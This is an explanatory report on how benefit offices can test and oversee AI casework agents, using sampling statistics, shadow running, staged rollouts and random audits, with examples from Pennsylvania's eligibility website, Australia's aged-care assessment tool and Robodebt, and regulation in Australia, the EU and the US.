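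Suppose the agent makes no mistakes in 300 randomly drawn files. An agent that was wrong in 1% of all cases would have only about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of getting all 300 right, so the office can be 95% confident that the true error rate is no higher than about 1%. But in a million decisions a year, a 1% error rate would mean 10,000 wrong ones.

If the agent makes no mistakes, the limit is approximately three divided by the number of files. A perfect result on 3,000 files would lower it to 0.1%, or 1,000 errors in a million decisions. A single mistake in 300 files would raise it from 1% to about 1.6%. Running the same 300 files ten times would show whether the agent is consistent but would not count as a sample of 3,000.

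Confirming the right answers takes a lot of staff time. If reinvestigating each file took half a day, 300 files would take one caseworker 150 working days. The office could not save that time by using the recorded decisions as the answers.

A random sample also gives little information about exceptions. If they make up 1% of the caseload, a sample of 300 will contain about three. Even if the agent handled all three correctly, its true error rate on exceptions could be as high as 63%. The office needs the random sample to estimate the agent's overall error rate, and the pairs to test whether it can handle the cases veterans worry about.

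### An audit of Pennsylvania's benefits website

A smaller project has already shown that much of this can work. In *Exposing Error in Poverty Management Technology*, Escher and Banovic (2020) audited "Do I Qualify?", a website where people in Pennsylvania could check whether they might be eligible for five kinds of benefit. The state refused to give them the program's code, so they tested the website without it.

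The researchers used census data to create 68,983 realistic households, and a script entered each one into the website and saved the result. A researcher trained in both law and computer science turned the written eligibility rules into a separate program. The team then looked for households for which the website and this program gave different results.

The website told every household that it did not qualify for help with child care, but 3,198 of them (4.6%) appeared to be eligible even on the strictest reading of the rules. It also told a family of five with an income of $828,500 that it could get free or cheaper school meals, although the limit was $55,815.

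To find the cause of one error, the researchers changed a single detail, as in the test with two hotels. The website had rejected a family of four for food aid. The parents earned $39,000 and their 16-year-old son earned $5,000, which together exceeded the $41,200 limit. When a researcher changed the son's income to zero, the website accepted the family. The rules exclude a schoolchild's earnings, so the website was wrongly counting them.

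Escher and Banovic also tested a change that should not have affected the results. The website asked some women and girls whether they had had an operation that prevents pregnancy, though the rules for cash aid did not mention this. The researchers took 9,074 households in which a member was listed as having had such an operation, removed that detail, and submitted the households again. The results were the same, so the intrusive question apparently had no effect.

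Their method covers only rules with one correct interpretation and takes the facts about each household as given, which is a serious limit for casework. When a website asks for monthly income and the data contain only a yearly figure, the method divides by twelve. That would give Marta a wage in December, as the trainee's calculation did, so the audit could miss an error that affects seasonal workers. The written rules can also be wrong. Pennsylvania's cash-aid manual still described a programme that had ended on 1 August 2019, and the researchers had to notice this themselves.

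An office could use the same approach to test an agent on the written rules, at a scale no team of experts could match. The experts could then focus on cases where the record is wrong or the manual leaves something out.

### Judging a case without being able to explain it

An office can test an agent for tacit knowledge that experienced staff cannot explain in an interview, because the test needs only cases and right answers. For example, if a caseworker picks out a false medical certificate and the doctor named on it confirms her suspicion, the office can mix that certificate with genuine ones and see whether the agent picks it out.

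*Developing and preliminary testing of temporal occlusion decision scenarios in dynamic contexts* takes a similar approach, arguing that researchers must get at expert knowledge "through other means than just asking", then turn it into scenarios and test them. In a temporal occlusion scenario, the action stops before the outcome is known. An office could show several veterans Marta's file up to just before the phone call and ask what they would do next. If they all say they would ring the accountant, and the payslips show that this was right, the office has a test case, even if nobody can say what made them suspicious.

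Sometimes the office can also find out why the caseworker objects by changing one feature of the certificate at a time, such as the signature, the date or the spacing of the stamp, and showing her each version. If she stops objecting when the spacing changes, she was probably reacting to the spacing. The office can then build a pair of certificates that differ only in their stamps.

Experienced staff can be wrong, though. If they disagree, or if they all suspect certificates from the same immigrant doctor, the office needs to find out what the right answer is before it scores an agent on it. Some cues also never reach a file, such as the smell of alcohol on a claimant. An agent can't smell alcohol, but a test can check whether it arranges a meeting when the papers don't explain why someone keeps missing appointments.

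The hardest answers to confirm depend on a changing local standard, such as what counts as a reasonable search for work. These cases need a date, and people who still know the area would have to judge them again at regular intervals.

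## Running agents beside staff before and after the handover

A prepared test contains only the exceptions that somebody remembered. The capture-recapture estimate can suggest that 20 more exist, but not what they are. To find them, an office has to give the agent live cases while experienced caseworkers are still there to decide the same ones.

### Deciding the same cases twice

In shadow running, a caseworker makes the actual decision on each new claim while the agent works on a copy of the file. The caseworker must not see the agent's answer before giving her own, because she might follow it or study the file harder than usual, and either would spoil the comparison.

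When the agent and the staff member reach different decisions, a third person judges between them. The judge gets both decisions in random order, without being told which is which, and can phone the employer to find out which was right. An agent's writing is often easy to recognise, so the office should first reduce both decisions to the same short form, with only the facts, the rule and the result.

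The judge should also check some of the files on which the agent and the caseworker agree. If an agent and a trainee had both followed the manual, they would both have sent Marta, the hotel cook, a demand for money, and nobody would have looked further. Suppose the agent and the caseworkers agree on 940 of 1,000 claims. Among the other 60, the judge finds that the agent was right in 20, the caseworker in 35 and neither in five, so the agent made 40 errors and the caseworkers made 25. The judge then reinvestigates 100 of the 940 agreed files and finds three wrong decisions, which suggests about 28 in all. Including these raises the error rate from 4% to 6.8% for the agent and from 2.5% to 5.3% for the caseworkers. Because the estimate of 28 is based on only three errors, the true number could be anywhere from about 6 to 80, and a larger sample would narrow that range.

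The 35 files on which only the caseworker was right are probably the most useful result. While she still remembers them, the office can ask her what she noticed, and some of her answers will describe exceptions that nobody had listed. The 20 files on which only the agent was right may reveal a bad habit among the staff.

An agent in a shadow run can't phone the hotel's accountant, because the accountant would then get two calls about the same cook. Instead, the office can hold back what the accountant told the caseworker and give it to the agent only if the agent asks. If the agent asks something the caseworker didn't, somebody has to put the question to the accountant, or the office won't learn whether it was a good question.

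The run should last a full year, because a test from April to September would miss the flags that arrive each February. Live files also contain things that the designer of a prepared test has to invent, such as unreadable scans or an employer that changed its payroll software last month.

### What governments have tried

No government seems to have published the results of a blind shadow run of an AI agent on casework in 2025 or 2026. Canada plans a similar test for payroll, comparing what Phoenix and its replacement pay the same employees.

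Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool is a rule-based program that sets funding for home care. In a 2023 trial, 22 organisations completed 22,002 assessments with it, according to the Australian Department of Health's *Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) Live Trial Final Report* (2024). The trial was meant to collect data for designing the funding levels and to learn whether assessors found the tool usable and effective. Its stated aims did not include comparing the tool's funding decisions with those of independent experts. The department also cites more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25, but EconoTimes reported that the Ombudsman found the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool.

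In June 2026 Senator David Pocock told health officials that nobody had asked independent clinicians to assess the same older Australians as the department's algorithm and compare the results. According to Rintoul's *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies*, the department's secretary, Blair Comley, could not confirm that anyone had. Comley said the department had checked the algorithm at many points during its design, and that it was hard to say whether the final version was "97 per cent the same" as the tested one. Checks during design are sensible, but a late change to the algorithm can still move people to a different funding level.

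Senator Pocock described a man with very poor sight who could reach his toilet because he knew the layout of his house, but could not see whether things were dirty or which medicines he was taking. The tool recorded him as mobile and continent and gave him level two funding. Pocock thought any experienced clinician would have chosen level four, but the man was still waiting for a reassessment, so this is only Pocock's opinion. Mark Aitken, who worked in aged care for 16 years, said he disagreed with the tool eight times out of ten, according to The Guardian's *Algorithm-based tool for home support funding is ‘cruel’ and ‘inhumane’*. Aitken may be unusual, but if assessors disagreed even a quarter as often, a blind comparison of 300 cases before the launch would have found about 60 disagreements.

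### A few offices at a time

Shadow running can't show how people respond to an agent's decisions, because the office never sends those decisions out. It can't show, for example, whether claimants misunderstand the agent's letters or whether fraudsters learn which stories it accepts. To find out, the office has to let the agent make real decisions, at first in only a few places.

In a staggered rollout, a department with 20 offices might start with five and leave the others as they are for comparison. It should choose the five at random, since managers would otherwise tend to volunteer their best-run offices. Suppose the share of claimants who lose benefits for not replying rises from 4% to 7% in the five offices and from 4% to 5% in the rest. One percentage point of the increase in the five offices would probably have happened anyway, so the agent seems to account for the other two. The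 comparison is less reliable if claimants who can't get through to the agent turn to neighbouring offices for help.

Indiana introduced its call centres in groups of counties, which let Wu and Meyer later measure the 15% fall in food aid enrolment. But the second group started only five months after the first. Families renewed their benefits every 6 to 12 months, so some in the first group had not yet faced a renewal under the new system. A department that wants to learn from each stage should wait at least one full renewal cycle before starting the next. A staged rollout also keeps caseworkers in the offices that have not yet switched, and they could take work back if the agent failed.

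### Why appeals are a poor alarm

After the handover, officials can't reliably judge the agent by how many people appeal, because many of those wronged may not. Suppose an office makes 10,000 decisions and 2,000 of them are wrong. If 5% of the people wronged appeal and win, only 100 decisions, or 1% of the total, will be reversed, although 20% were wrong. The number of reversals can also stay the same while the decisions get worse. If errors doubled to 4,000 but the agent's letters were so persuasive that only 2.5% of those wronged appealed and won, there would still be 100 reversals.

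Australia's aged care minister, Sam Rae, has twice drawn this kind of conclusion about the assessment tool. In March he said that 800 requests for review out of 180,000 assessments suggested the system was working well, according to the Australian Department of Health's *TV interview with Minister Rae, Sky News* (2026). By June there had been 260,000 assessments, and about 0.5 per cent of people had asked for a review. Rae inferred that the system was accurate "well above 99 per cent of the time", according to the department's *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Radio Perth* (2026).

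This treats everyone who didn't ask for a review as correctly assessed. Some families told HelloCare (2026) that they were reluctant to ask because a review might leave them with less. Aged Care Insite reported that Geoff Rowe, who runs an advocacy organisation for older and disabled people, also said the low number was not evidence that the system works well.

The results of the reviews are less reassuring. Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that the department had finalised 606 of 989 requests by early June. It upheld 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132, which is 59% of the 224 decisions in those two groups. People withdrew another 215 requests, and 102 had no legal standing. The 59% isn't the tool's error rate either, but the sudden rise in requests, from 170 in the whole of 2024–25 under the old system, was a good reason to start an audit, even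 though more assessments and more publicity may explain part of it.

A random audit measures the error rate directly. If the office with 2,000 wrong decisions reinvestigated 400 of its 10,000 files, it would expect to find about 80 errors. The estimate would be 20%, with a margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 400), or about 4 percentage points either way. The margin depends almost entirely on how many files the office checks, so 400 would work about as well for Australia's 260,000 assessments. If Rae is right, the auditors would find about four errors or fewer. At half a day per file, the audit would take one person 200 working days, or about a year. Home care needs are harder to establish than a date on a payslip, so two clinicians should assess each person separately to show how often experts disagree.

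Rare but serious decisions need a separate sample. Between April 2022 and July 2024, another Australian system automatically and unlawfully cancelled the benefits of 964 jobseekers, according to Green Left's *Ombudsman releases scathing report on ‘Robodebt 2.0’* (2025). IOI's *Automation* (2025) explains that the system had not been updated when the law changed, and it cancelled payments without considering people's circumstances. There were only about 35 cancellations a month, so a general sample of 400 files could miss them all. A reviewer who opened a handful of the cancelled cases would probably have seen that nobody had considered the person's circumstances.

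### When to hand over and when to stop

An office should decide what counts as good enough before it sees any results. Robodebt went ahead without a proper evaluation of its pilots, and Canada gave its pay advisers notice before Phoenix worked. The limits could depend on how much harm an error does, as in this invented example:

| Decision | Highest acceptable error rate | Files to audit if none is wrong |
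|---|---:|---:|
| Approve a routine claim | 2% | 150 |
| Refuse or cut a benefit | 1% | 300 |
| Demand money back | 0.5% | 600 |
| Find fraud | Staff decide | – |

The last column shows how many randomly chosen files the office would have to reinvestigate, without finding an error, to be 95% confident that the agent is within the limit. The caseworkers may not meet these limits themselves. If the shadow run shows that caseworkers get 5% of refusals wrong, the office could reasonably accept an agent that gets 3% wrong.

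The office can use the same limits to decide when to stop, but an audit takes months and staff may notice a problem in a day. Michigan's director switched off the automatic fraud findings after employees complained, whereas Colleen Taylor's emails about Robodebt changed nothing. Staff need a way to halt the agent that does not depend on the managers responsible for the savings. The office could let any caseworker pause one type of file, such as every flag from one employer, until someone outside the project has investigated. A needless pause would delay those files by a few days.

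Australia's aged care system allowed much less. From 29 June 2026, according to SBS, someone could send an assessment back if it contained a clear data-entry error. This rule would not have helped the man who knew his way to the toilet, because his answers were correct.

Switching the agent off for all claims takes more people. Suppose an office receives 100,000 claims a year and has kept 20 of its 100 caseworkers, each of whom can decide 1,000 a year. Without the agent, about 1,500 claims a week would pile up. The office should therefore cut posts in stages, well after the agent has met its limits, and make sure it can take back at least the riskiest decisions.

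The remaining experts also need ordinary cases to stay skilled. The office could send them a random 10% of claims, or 500 each a year, though nobody knows whether 500 is enough. This would leave half their time for audits and escalated cases. If they decided these claims without seeing the agent's answers, the shadow run would in effect continue, and beginners could learn by working on the same files.

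Restarting an agent should require the same evidence as starting it. The Australian government began suspending its harshest penalties for jobseekers in 2024 and then set aside A$44 million, largely for human decision-makers (The Point, *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report*, 2026). The penalties were due to resume in late October 2026 (Brookes, *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot*, 2026). The department pointed to changes in its IT, guidance and training. Welfare advocates said the government had not shown how it had dealt with the unlawful decisions.

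### Oversight after approval

Public bodies may find continuous checking difficult because they tend to oversee software by approving it. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025), in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, interviewed six German officials from six agencies. Project teams at these agencies consulted the data protection or security unit at specific points, such as when they started a project or began using a new kind of data. Oversight largely stopped after approval. Some officials said they reduced a project's scope before showing it to these units, and many busy staff saw overseeing imperfect software as one more burden.

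Schmitz and colleagues argue that agents will produce too many events for a separate unit to follow, so the departments that use them must do much of the oversight, with some central control. They want operational staff to help design the tests and the screens that staff use to supervise an agent. Their sample is very small and came from a course on AI that Schmitz coordinated, but their description of approval as a single event fits Robodebt and the aged care tool well. An office that approves an agent only once might not notice when its supplier replaces the underlying model. It should treat every new model as a new agent and repeat the shadow run, at least on a sample of files.

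The paper calls public-sector tasks "comprehensively documented", citing earlier research. But it also warns designers not to assume they can observe a whole process, because many offices still do part of the work by hand. This warning is hard to reconcile with the claim of comprehensive documentation, and it is a better starting point for anyone replacing caseworkers.

### What the rules require

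The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions in Australia, with a clear route to review, a plain explanation of how the process works, and rules and algorithms that independent experts could examine. It also proposed a body to monitor and audit such systems. The government promised to consider both ideas (iTnews, *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*) and held a consultation that ended in January 2025 (Attorney-General's Department, *Automated Decision-Making Reform*, 2025). In July 2026 it was still only asking the Attorney-General to develop the framework (iTnews, *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*). Only four of the 23 agencies authorised to automate decisions disclosed that they did so.

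In September the independent member of parliament Kate Chaney introduced a bill to put both recommendations into law, The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* reported. The bill would require human oversight and a power to override high-risk decisions. The government is unlikely to support the bill because it is developing its own safeguards, according to Kate Chaney MP's *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026). Parliament passed changes to the national disability scheme in August, Weisenberger (2026) reported in *Robodebt encore?*. The bill for those changes, as drafted, allowed computers to make discretionary decisions, and Santow and Sacher (2026) criticised it for having so few safeguards.

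The EU's AI Act classes systems that decide who is eligible for essential public benefits as high-risk, but its list doesn't include ordinary tax assessments or building permits. Public bodies using a high-risk system will have to assess its effect on fundamental rights, monitor it, and assign oversight to competent people with the authority and ability to override or stop it. According to The National Law Review, an amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits. The Dutch government expects its first savings in 2027, so agents could be deciding benefit claims before the duties apply.

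The White House budget office (OMB) sets minimum practices for US federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI in its April 2025 memo, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. These include human oversight, safeguards against serious failures, timely human review for people harmed by a decision, and feedback from users and the public, according to Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order*. A second OMB memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), requires a way for staff to report a language model's outputs, but only those that breach its principles on unbiased AI. That rule might not cover a caseworker's report that an agent had misread a hotel's payroll dates.

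None of these rules explicitly requires an office to find out what its staff know that nobody has written down. The closest are the Australian recommendations on listening to front-line staff and the proposals that senior managers spend time in front-line jobs and that the benefits agency consider a training college. American agencies could also learn a good deal from user feedback if they counted caseworkers as users and consulted them before dismissing them. The European assessment could easily include a question about any checks staff make that aren't in a manual or log.

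### The price of waiting

During a shadow run, the office pays for both the agent and all its caseworkers. Canada's Phoenix pay system was supposed to save C$70 million a year, so the nine-month delay that IBM says it wanted would have cost about C$53 million in lost savings. The Senate committee later put the unplanned spending at C$2.2 billion, or about 31 years of the expected savings. Running both systems during those nine months would probably have revealed many of the errors, though the delay itself would not have repaired the software. Most projects go less badly than Phoenix, so an ordinary office can't count on a shadow run to prevent a loss of that size.

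Delay also harms people waiting for help. SBS reported that John Wilson, an Australian, died in late April 2026, three weeks before his home care funding arrived. In HelloCare's *Robo aged care?* (2026), Rae says the reforms cut the wait for an assessment from as much as ten months to less than one. If the tool produced even part of that improvement, a year of shadow running would have kept many people waiting longer. But Wilson's funding came late under the new system, and according to Yesil Science, a Senate committee found in November that flawed scoring was causing severe delays.

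An office can hand over different kinds of decisions at different times. Auditing 150 routine approvals would take one caseworker about 75 working days, or five caseworkers three weeks. If the agent passed, it could start approving straightforward claims while staff kept deciding refusals, debts and accusations of fraud for the full year. The office would still have to audit the approvals, because paying claims quickly with too few checks proved very expensive in Michigan during the pandemic. Marta's case would stay with a caseworker until the agent had been through at least one February.
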